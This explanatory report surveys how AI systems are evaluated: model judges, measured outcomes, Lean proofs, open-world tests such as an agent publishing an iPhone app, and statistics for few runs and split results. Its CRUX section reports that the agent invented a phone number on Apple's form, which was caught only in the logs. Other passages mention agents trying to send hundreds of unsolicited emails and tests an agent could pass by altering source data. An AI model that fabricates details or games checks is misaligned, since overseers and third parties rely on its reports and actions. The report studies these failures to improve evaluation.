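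A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for five prompts, or about six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. A funder would normally take longer. With more time, the researchers might agree more and might also prefer different proposals.

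Model judges do much better on narrow questions. The grading programs for KNOWS, which check one property of a finished file at a time, agreed with an expert 82% of the time. The comparison with TASTE is loose, because the KNOWS programs use a model judge only for properties they can't read directly from the file. The results may differ because someone has already decided what matters in a slide deck before the judge sees it, while a judge of research proposals has to weigh novelty against practicality, and experts disagree about how to do that.

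Two judges can differ even with written instructions. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet review 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. The judges decided whether each agent had really failed and, if so, why. They differed on the verdict or the reason in 74 runs. People then reviewed those runs and 30 on which the two models agreed. Using judges from different developers is an inexpensive way to find the cases that most need a person's attention.

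Agreement with experts is also different from being right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI systems' research ideas match the papers that human researchers go on to publish. This measures how well a system anticipates a research community's choices, not the merit of its ideas, since a valuable direction might be one that nobody pursued. In a blind comparison with human papers that also didn't match, experts rated the unmatched AI ideas as less feasible and less likely to succeed.

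### Measuring the outcome

Some tasks can be graded by measuring the effect of the work, so nobody has to judge it. For example, a benchmark can time a program before and after an agent changes it and confirm that the new version still gives correct results. This suits tasks with no upper limit on quality, because a better result always gets a better measurement.

The measurement may be less dependable than it looks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested three benchmarks of this kind. Each includes human-written reference solutions that are supposed to make programs faster. Chen and colleagues ran all 740 solutions three times on each of four types of cloud computer, then checked whether every run still met the benchmark's own standard for a valid task.

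| Benchmark | Tasks | Valid in every run | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf did worst because its reference solutions hardly change the running time. Its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but even a tiny fluctuation can hide an improvement of 0.03%. Designers can avoid this by choosing tasks where the reference solution's improvement is much larger than the variation between runs.

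Even when timings are accurate, the ranking of systems depends on the scoring formula. GSO and SWE-fficiency tested the same eight systems but ordered 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. SWE-fficiency's formula penalizes very slow results so heavily that a system's ten worst tasks, out of 498, accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty, six of the eight systems changed rank.

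*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses measured outcomes to grade AI research. It defines experimental taste as skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result. The Researcher then plans its next experiment, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, and the benchmark grades its final submission on another.

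For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience relevant to their tasks. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, and the better attempt set the baseline. The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours / model's processor hours.

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, and an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

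The measured rate of progress depends on which measure is applied to the same runs. The compute multiplier of leading models, which reflects how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated how good each model's final result was, regardless of how quickly it got there. That measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

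TasteVal's tasks are open-ended because they have no practical upper limit, but their goals are fixed. To see how much the fixed goals helped the models, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring function from four tasks, told the models only that a hidden score existed, and left them to work out how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring function, so the lower figures also understate how the models would compare with experts who lacked it. Opus 5.0 often built its own tests, using public data to approximate the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing instead, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly.

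A good score is also weak evidence of originality. A model classified 540 of the submissions by how new their methods were and found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. The human submissions all fell into the same three less original categories as the AI submissions, so this result doesn't show a weakness specific to AI systems. The tasks evidently reward skill in combining and adjusting known methods. They also don't test the ability to choose problems worth studying, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge.

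On TASTE, Claude Opus 5 performed close to chance at judging research proposals, yet it roughly matched the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks with the scoring function available. One likely reason is that a model that runs a poor experiment on TasteVal sees the result and can try something else, while a model judging a proposal has to predict what other researchers would prefer without running anything.

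### Checking a proof

In mathematics, a computer can confirm that an answer is correct even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. A person or an AI system first translates the problem into a formal language such as Lean. The system being tested then writes a proof in the same language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check works the same way even if the proof is thousands of lines long and uses methods no one expected.

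The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended problem. For example, subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, whereas in ordinary arithmetic two different whole numbers never have a difference of zero. A careless translation of a problem about differences could therefore have an easy solution that doesn't solve the original. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to check the statement, but not the whole proof.

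Formal checking also can't determine whether a theorem matters or whether its proof contains a new idea. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is partly an attempt to find new ideas. Its problems are unsolved and have a reasonable chance of requiring ideas that people would recognize as new, so any AI solution is worth examining for something surprising. After a solution is shown to be correct, mathematicians still have to read it and decide whether its approach is original.

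Another advantage of unsolved problems is that models can't have memorized the answers. But they are a poor measure of capability, because a model that solves none of them might have been close or might have made no progress, and some problems may have no solution of the kind sought. Even so, they are within the scope of current AI research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve mathematical problems that had long been open.

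### Subjective grades and narrow tasks

Critics of graded judgment can cite the 53% agreement among TASTE's researchers. If a different panel would have chosen different winners, a score partly measures who was on the panel. Developers might also train models to please the graders. Anthropic prefers objective tests for a safety reason in its work on automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that look for ways to correct faults in other models. Flawed human judgment could let an agent's mistakes pass unnoticed on tasks that are hard to supervise, so Anthropic's agents work on problems where a benchmark determines whether a correction succeeded.

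A benchmark restricted to problems with known correct answers leaves out much of the work people want done. Epoch AI observes that most benchmarking has focused on narrowly defined tasks, and that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Baig and colleagues give forecasting the risks of future AI systems as an example of safety research for which no correct answer is available. Such forecasting would still be important if benchmarks left it out, but developers would learn nothing about how well their systems do it.

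Automatic checks also depend on their designers' judgments about what to test, so their scores can be reproducible but consistently wrong. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, an agent has to upload a table of users. Six tests confirm that the agent's program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file's contents with the original table. Hua and colleagues examined the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13, an agent could alter the source data and still pass.

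Checks can also be too strict. Dong and colleagues audited 150 recorded failures and attributed 15.3% of them to errors in the benchmark. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its result, and in 7 the task was broken. WebArena's checker, for instance, rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so the audit can't show how often benchmarks accept bad work. Of the 24 failures they reviewed from WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software, 23 were real failures and they couldn't determine the other.

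Subjective grading is most open to objection when the designer uses a judge even though a reliable check exists. Where no such check exists, designers can at least measure the subjectivity by having several experts grade the same work and publishing how often they agree. Readers can then interpret a model's score of 60%, for example, knowing that experts agree with each other 77% of the time.

Several newer benchmarks use different methods to grade different parts of the same result. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a data analysis test in which a model judge decides whether an answer is correct, but a numerical check can overrule it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase*, a test of office work, grades pass/fail whether a model followed its instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. It then uses paired comparisons to grade the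 quality of the analysis and presentation. A medical benchmark could do the same, with accuracy and safety as pass/fail requirements, so that a dangerous answer couldn't win because it was better written.

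## Testing agents on a few long tasks in the real world

In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, each task has to be cheap to run, precisely specified and free of human help, which rules out most projects that would take a person weeks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and closely studying what it does. They call this an *open-world evaluation* and want it to complement benchmarks. It differs from a typical benchmark in five ways.

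| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, closed off from the outside world | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many interdependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may also clear obstacles unrelated to the capability |
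| Method of evaluation | One aggregate score over many runs | Close analysis of logs, the records of what the agent did |

Whether a test counts as an open-world evaluation depends on several dimensions together. Claude Plays Pokémon, in which an Anthropic model played a video game for weeks, took place in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues count it because it was one long task that people examined in detail. They don't count Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, because its main purpose was to fix the flaws. The same tasks can also be classified differently depending on who grades the work. GDPval resembles an open-world evaluation when experts do the grading, while GDPval-AA, which uses model judges, is more like an ordinary agent benchmark.

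### How benchmarks can overstate and understate capability

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate capability because any task precise enough to grade automatically can also be trained on. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at practice tasks, and these tasks increasingly resemble benchmark items. A model can then do well on new items of the same kind but still struggle with real work, where instructions are often vague. Optimizing for benchmark scores can also make a model less useful. For example, a model scores higher on multiple-choice medical questions if it always guesses, but a model that admits uncertainty would be more useful to a doctor.

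Benchmarks can also understate capability. An agent that could do a task may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors. A person could solve the CAPTCHA for the agent in seconds, but doing this across hundreds of tasks is impractical. Spending thousands of dollars on each attempt is also too expensive in a large benchmark, and average scores describe typical attempts rather than the best ones. Policymakers who want early warning need to know the best an agent can do with ample resources, since a capability that appears only under favorable conditions may soon become widespread.

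Testing in a real setting helps avoid overstating what an agent can do, while human help and a large budget help avoid understating it. An evaluation that combines all three shows what the agent can achieve in the real world with support, which may be much more than a customer would get from it without that support.

### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues run a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to carry out such evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already test coding, so the researchers were more interested in the steps around it, such as obtaining security certificates, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and passing its review.

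The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use a browser and a command line over long periods. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation, partly because a capable model might work that out anyway. They also told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, but handing over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs would not. Setting everything up took about eight hours of staff time and $50. Two dry runs, which stopped short of submitting an app, exposed faults in the setup.

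In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Three interventions were due to Apple's rules, which, for example, block automated clicks on login confirmations, and the fourth was a restart after OpenClaw crashed. Only the fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details it had already received, then found a stored key when prompted. Kapoor and colleagues classify this as a failure of memory management and not a missing capability, but a user who wanted to leave the agent unattended would still have had to step in.

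The run cost about $991. Development and submission cost $25, and almost all the rest paid for checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30, which made the wait much more expensive. Partway through, the agent delegated the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter memory files, though it had not been told to save money. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the higher rate would have cost about $8,400.

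A pass mark would have shown only that Apple published the app. The agent had also invented a phone number, which nobody noticed until Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the logs. It filled in Apple's form with a number reserved for use in fiction, although it asked for help with the login details in the same run. The researchers think their warning about avoidable requests for help may have encouraged this.

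The app also had a sound switch that did nothing and an App Store screenshot with formatting errors, so Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the researchers could not test whether the agent could respond to a rejection. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon flood the store with spam.

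### Writing a research paper

The second CRUX experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other required building a detector that warns when a model's predictions from tables of data are becoming less accurate. The agents could not have found either paper online or seen it in training. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results.

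The two papers scored 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) on a conference scale from 1 to 6, but the engineering went well. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature thoroughly enough to impress the reviewers. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

The logs show signs of poor research judgment. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents could ask an AI reviewer for feedback, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

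To check whether a broken tool or an unsuitable model had caused these failures, the team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. Many of the same problems appeared, but this agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. The experiment's design may have contributed to the weak papers, because the agents had to produce a finished paper and had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. The logs are much weaker evidence of why the agents acted as they did than of what they did, and the collaborators disagree about whether the failures reflect poor judgment, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an idea.

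### A compiler and a café

In Anthropic's best-known experiment of this kind, 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000 (Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). The 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites.

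The compiler still calls on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Even with every optimization turned on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with none. By the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke existing features. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with what a good compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the dispute to uncertainty about what the experiment measured. They consider the experiment strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, and weaker evidence that the compiler meets professional standards.

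The agents wrote the compiler, while Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and working environment that guided them. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he built a test that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. The result therefore shows what agents can do when an expert designs their tests, which is less than full autonomy.

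Running Andon Café is a much more loosely specified task. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by giving them businesses to run, put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of the Stockholm café in April 2026. People prepare and serve the food. Epoch AI expects more tests like this, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks.

The café looked promising at first, with revenue of more than $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May sales had reached only $5,700 and the agent had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) puts the starting budget higher, at about $28,000, and reports that 93.8% of it was gone in under three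 months. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the day's revenue.

The agent's actions are more informative than the café's loss. Landymore reports that the agent obtained permits, arranged electricity and advertised for staff, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs staff member suspects that past orders drop out of the model's context window. But no person ran a similar café in the same place for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the agent's decisions rather than the location or the cost of opening.

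The human contribution can also be unclear. In August 2026, an agent running Andon Labs' San Francisco shop fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that the agent had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the agent recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. When someone asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, the shop's agent replied in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes most decisions without human input and consults "the Board" when it meets constraints, but this description can't replace the logs.

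### What a few runs can establish

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent run of a task. The chance that it succeeds in all of n runs is pⁿ. If all n runs do succeed, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is

0.05^(1/n).

If the true success rate were below 0.05^(1/n), n successes in n runs would happen less than 5% of the time, so 0.05^(1/n) is a 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate. By the same reasoning, n failures in n runs give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

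| Number of runs | Lower bound if all succeed | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

If an agent publishes an app in a single test, we know it can do the task, but we have almost no evidence of how reliably, because the result is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. A single failure proves even less, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time will occasionally fail. For example, Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the test once would have had a 70% chance of seeing the model fail.

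As in the earlier example of fifty attempts, even an unreliable agent will probably succeed if it tries often enough. In general, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 5% success rate, a spammer who submits 100 apps can expect about five to be published and has a 99.4% chance of publishing at least one. The CRUX app cost $25 to build and submit, so 100 attempts at that price would cost $2,500. A single success was therefore enough reason to warn Apple.

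The formula also shows how selective reporting can mislead. If 20 teams each try a task once with a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If only a successful team publishes, readers see one success in one run. That success still shows that the task is feasible, but the lower bound no longer holds, because it assumes that a failure would also have been published. Kirgis and colleagues raise the same concern about AI-written research, since a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

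Even ten successes with the same app would establish reliability only for that app, and a breathing exercise app is much simpler than a banking app. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same from run to run. None of the five runs in the research experiment, including two early pilots, produced a paper of the required standard. If the runs had been identical, the upper bound on the success rate would be 45%, but they differed in research question, model or settings. The logs provide better evidence, because if agents make similar mistakes with time and money left, bad luck or a tight budget is less likely to explain their failure.

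One good run can be just as unrepresentative. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing long AI research projects, found that they sometimes reach competitive solutions but don't consistently repeat their best work. More runs would help, but ten runs of the app experiment would cost about $10,000 without cheaper monitoring, and ten compiler runs would cost about $200,000.

### Objections and recommendations

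Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers can't replicate an open-world evaluation exactly, and that two groups running similar tests may get results they can't compare. They accept this because standardization is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic. Publishing the logs at least lets outsiders check the analysis. For example, *Transect* (2026), a paper on a tool for studying long runs, uses one of the CRUX research runs to trace how the work proceeded and where the computing effort went. Outsiders could use the app's logs to confirm that the agent invented a phone number, but not to find out how often it would do so again.

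The evaluations also can't rank models cleanly, because two runs by the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Kapoor and colleagues recommend using them to discover what an agent can do and leaving rankings to other tests. Large differences between models can still be visible, as when Carlini gave the same compiler project to several generations of Claude. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could.

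Proponents argue that researchers should allow human help and record it, because it gets an agent past irrelevant obstacles. Critics object that the help makes it hard to say what the agent achieved. Even with a record, researchers have to judge which obstacles were irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, call their decision to blame the OpenClaw crash on infrastructure a judgment call.

Their answer is weakest on the changing internet. An agent may look up a solution instead of working one out, and more solutions will be online a year later, so results from different years aren't comparable. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks with internet access have the same problem, and that sandboxes avoid it only by being less realistic. Some designs reduce the problem. Carlini's agents had no internet access, and the research experiment used questions with no published answers.

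Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations, which they describe as preliminary.

| Recommendation | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| State which capability the test measures and what a success would show | Readers judged the compiler by different standards |
| Record when, why and how people intervene | Unrecorded help makes an agent look more autonomous |
| Analyze the logs and publish them | A pass mark would have hidden the invented phone number |
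| Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent | In AI Village, a long-running experiment, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails |
| Do dry runs first | Faults in the setup can spoil the main run |
| Report the cost | Agents often achieve more with a larger budget |

They also suggest reporting the success rate per dollar, or the chance of at least one success in many tries, when researchers can afford enough runs.

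Researchers who follow all six could still choose the task and interpret the logs in ways that suit their views. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence, and their negative result supports that position. To limit the effect of these views, they recorded collaborators' predictions in advance, reported disagreements over interpretation and published the expert reviews along with the logs. They also invite researchers who disagree with them to collaborate on later experiments, and argue that such evaluations are most persuasive when people with different views conduct them.

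## What a single average hides and how to report results separately

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks needs a summary, but *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual average gives too little information for decisions about safety or use.

They first note that in the BIG-bench collection, a test of sports understanding counts as much toward the overall score as a test of causal reasoning. Equal weighting treats the two as equally important, a judgment that researchers seldom explain or defend.

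An average also hides where a system fails. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru of software that classifies faces as male or female. One system was right 90% of the time overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The same system's accuracy would be 82% on a test set split evenly between these two groups, and 96% on one with a tenth darker-skinned women and the rest lighter-skinned men.

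Readers can't fix either problem unless they have the result for each item. In a 2018 analysis that Burnell and colleagues cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Without those results, anyone who wants a breakdown has to run the tests again, which can cost more than $9,000 for one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish breakdowns alongside or instead of the average, and to release every system's result on every item.

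Weights can determine a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 80 items that test recall of facts and 20 that test planning.

| | Recall (80 items) | Planning (20 items) | Plain average | Skills weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 65% | 77% | 72.5% |

If planning makes up a fraction w of the total weight, model A scores 90 − 60w and model B scores 80 − 15w, so B leads whenever w is more than 2/9, or about 22%. The plain average gives planning a weight of 20% only because the designer happened to write 20 planning items. Adding three more planning items with the same success rates would put B ahead. A is the better choice for someone who wants a reference tool and B for someone who wants help organizing a project, and neither person needs an overall score to decide.

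Weights matter much less when the same models lead on every skill. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on 120 tasks that involve building interactive data dashboards. Giving every task equal weight left the order unchanged, and giving every topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose scores were too close to tell apart. Most benchmark rankings would be this stable if one general factor explained nearly all the differences between models. The choice of weights may therefore make a ranking arbitrary, but it doesn't always, and a designer can check by recalculating the ranking with other reasonable weights.

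### Levels at which to split results

The right breakdown depends on the decision that the results are meant to inform.

| Level | What to report | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Each system's result on every item | Which items to repair or remove |
| Skill | A score for each kind of work | Which system to use for a particular job |
| Difficulty | Scores on easy, medium and hard items | How demanding a job to give a system |
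| User group | Scores for different groups of people | Whether the system is fair and safe to deploy |
| Tools and budget | Scores with different software and spending limits | How much to spend, or what a well-funded attacker could do |

A model's rank on Design Arena, a public leaderboard based on Elo ratings, can vary widely with the kind of work. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined a snapshot from August 19, 2026. On the leaderboard for models, Kimi K3 was in the top percentile on all five tasks, so a single overall rank would have lost little. On the leaderboard for agents, it was at or near the top for web apps, full-stack development, slides and mobile apps, but only at the 54.3rd percentile for native Android apps. Claude Fable 5 was in the top percentile for native Android apps. GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from the 87.5th percentile on slides to the 34.2nd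 on mobile apps.

A company that builds Android apps could choose badly if it relied on Kimi K3's overall position. But percentiles show only rank, so the drop from the top to the middle could reflect a large or small difference in quality. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results by task and naming the software and environment in which each model ran.

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that build games in Roblox Studio, provides evidence that such differences are more than luck. It tested 13 models, with 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks. The five best models had overall success rates between 50.6% and 51.7%. The best and worst of these five were 5.0 percentage points apart on the 59 tasks that required writing or rewriting scripts, and 12.5 points apart on the 25 that required only changes to the game's scene. Among all 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro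 ranked first on script tasks and eighth on scene tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranked fifth on script tasks and first on scene tasks.

Smaller groups of tasks produce bigger gaps by chance, so Turkel and colleagues simulated five identical models with the same average success rate on each task. The typical gap between the best and worst simulated models was 2.3 points on script tasks and 4.0 on scene tasks, well below the real gaps. On the full set, the simulated gap was 2.0 points, larger than the real gap of 1.1. The overall ranking of the five leaders is therefore no more informative than a ranking of identical models, but the separate rankings reflect real differences.

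The same method works for single tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by 0.1 points overall, yet their success rates differed significantly on 17 tasks, eight of which favored one model and nine the other. Two identical models would differ significantly on about 0.6 tasks by chance. Ten of the 84 tasks can't affect any ranking, because no model ever solved six of them and every model always solved the other four.

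Averaging can also favor a model that is never the best at anything. TabArena compares 27 models that make predictions from tables of data, using 51 datasets. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) added an imaginary model that ranked sixth on every dataset and found that it came first overall on both Elo and average rank. A model that ranked first on 70% of the datasets and twentieth on the rest would have an average rank of 6.7 and finish behind the model that always ranked sixth. Another imaginary model, which always ranked either first or last, missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five measures even when it ranked first on more than half of the datasets.

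The model that steadily places sixth may well be the best choice for someone who needs a single default for unfamiliar data, and Tschalzev and colleagues consider averages suitable for that purpose. A researcher who can try several models would rather know which ones have strengths that no other model matches. Nine of the 27 models, including some with mediocre averages, were significantly better than every other model on at least one dataset. RealMLP, which led the leaderboard when TabArena first appeared, was not one of the nine and reached the best level on only two datasets.

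Scores should also be reported separately by tools and token budget, since models got up to 59% further in AISI's simulated attacks when they had ten times as many tokens. Developers rarely report these conditions. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had two outside coders examine 41 documents, including developers' releases and evaluation papers, and found that only 13% reported budgets. The coders often disagreed about how to classify the documents, so the percentage is rough.

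### Choosing weights as incentives

Some benchmark users will still want one number, and developers will try to raise it. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the choice of weights as an incentive problem. A benchmark designer announces the weights, and an AI developer then decides where to focus its effort. The best weights depend on how much society values progress on each item, how easily the developer can make that progress, and how much the results vary by chance.

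The simplest version has one item with weight v. A higher weight encourages more effort, which raises performance by xv, where x measures how easily the item improves. If society values each unit of performance at w, the benefit is wxv. The effort costs ½xv². Luck adds another cost, because a developer that dislikes risk is reluctant to invest in a result that may not appear in the score. If s is the variance and r the developer's dislike of risk, this cost is ½rsv². The designer chooses v to maximize

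wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²,

which gives

v = xw / (x + rs).

Suppose w and r are both 1. An item with x = 4 and s = 1 gets a weight of 0.8. The weight falls to 0.5 if the item is harder to improve, with x = 1, or if x stays at 4 but the variance rises to 4. An item with no social value gets no weight, however precise it is. With many items, the formula uses matrices, because one kind of training can improve several items at once.

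Haupt and colleagues estimated the three inputs for items in OLMES, a standard collection that includes MMLU. To estimate social value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to do or help with. Every mathematics item in their sample ranked below at least one general-knowledge item on the workers' preferences. To estimate ease of improvement, they compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of training. Half of the items improved most cheaply through training on example answers, and 14% through more of the initial training on general text, which typically cost 29 times as much. An equally weighted average would therefore encourage developers to concentrate on the first group. Variance also differed widely. After an adjustment for difficulty, results on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, were about three times as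 noisy as those on MMLU.

Mathematics received a low value because Haupt and colleagues asked only workers. They acknowledge that their measure omits consumers, scientific users and safety, and mathematics might score much better if it included them. The models they tested were far smaller than leading ones, and they have not yet calculated a full set of recommended weights. The formula is also unsuitable for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a regulator wants to measure skill at cyberattacks without encouraging developers to raise it.

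### How splitting results creates errors

Smaller groups of items give less precise scores. If a system succeeds on a proportion p of n randomly chosen items, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 50% on 20 items, this margin is ±22 percentage points. With 80 items it would fall to ±11, and a margin of ±5 would require about 384 items per group. In the earlier example, model A's one-point overall lead has a margin of about ±12 points, so it is no evidence that A is better. Model B's 35-point lead in planning is probably real, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 64 points.

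Running the same tasks again does little to reduce the uncertainty in a benchmark score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models five times on each of 100 software tasks. The scores barely changed between runs, and most of the uncertainty came from which tasks the benchmark included. The game-building results have the same limit. Sixteen attempts per task show convincingly that the leading models differ on those 25 scene tasks, but another 25 tasks might produce a different ranking.

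Researchers sometimes have too little data to compare models within groups. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on psychology experiments, has at most ten sessions per combination of model and task. Model rankings appear to vary by task, but the uncertainty ranges overlap on most tasks. The paper therefore reports the separate scores but bases its conclusions only on the aggregates.

Splitting results also multiplies the number of comparisons. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ten models form 45, and testing each pair on five skills takes 225 tests. If all the models were equally good, about 11 of those tests would still show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which uncorrected tests of this kind produced unstable rankings.

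A developer can exploit this by publishing only the breakdowns that make its product look good. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving any item, and a benchmark tests ten skills with 20 items each. The first model has a 13% chance of leading by at least 20 percentage points on any given skill, and a 76% chance of doing so on at least one of the ten. Its developer could announce a large lead in legal reasoning, for example, and every published figure would be correct. An average over all 200 items gives the developer much less freedom to choose a favorable result, which is a good reason to keep publishing it. Haupt and colleagues note that developers can also choose which benchmarks to enter and which scores to disclose, a problem their theory doesn't solve.

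### Making separate results more reliable

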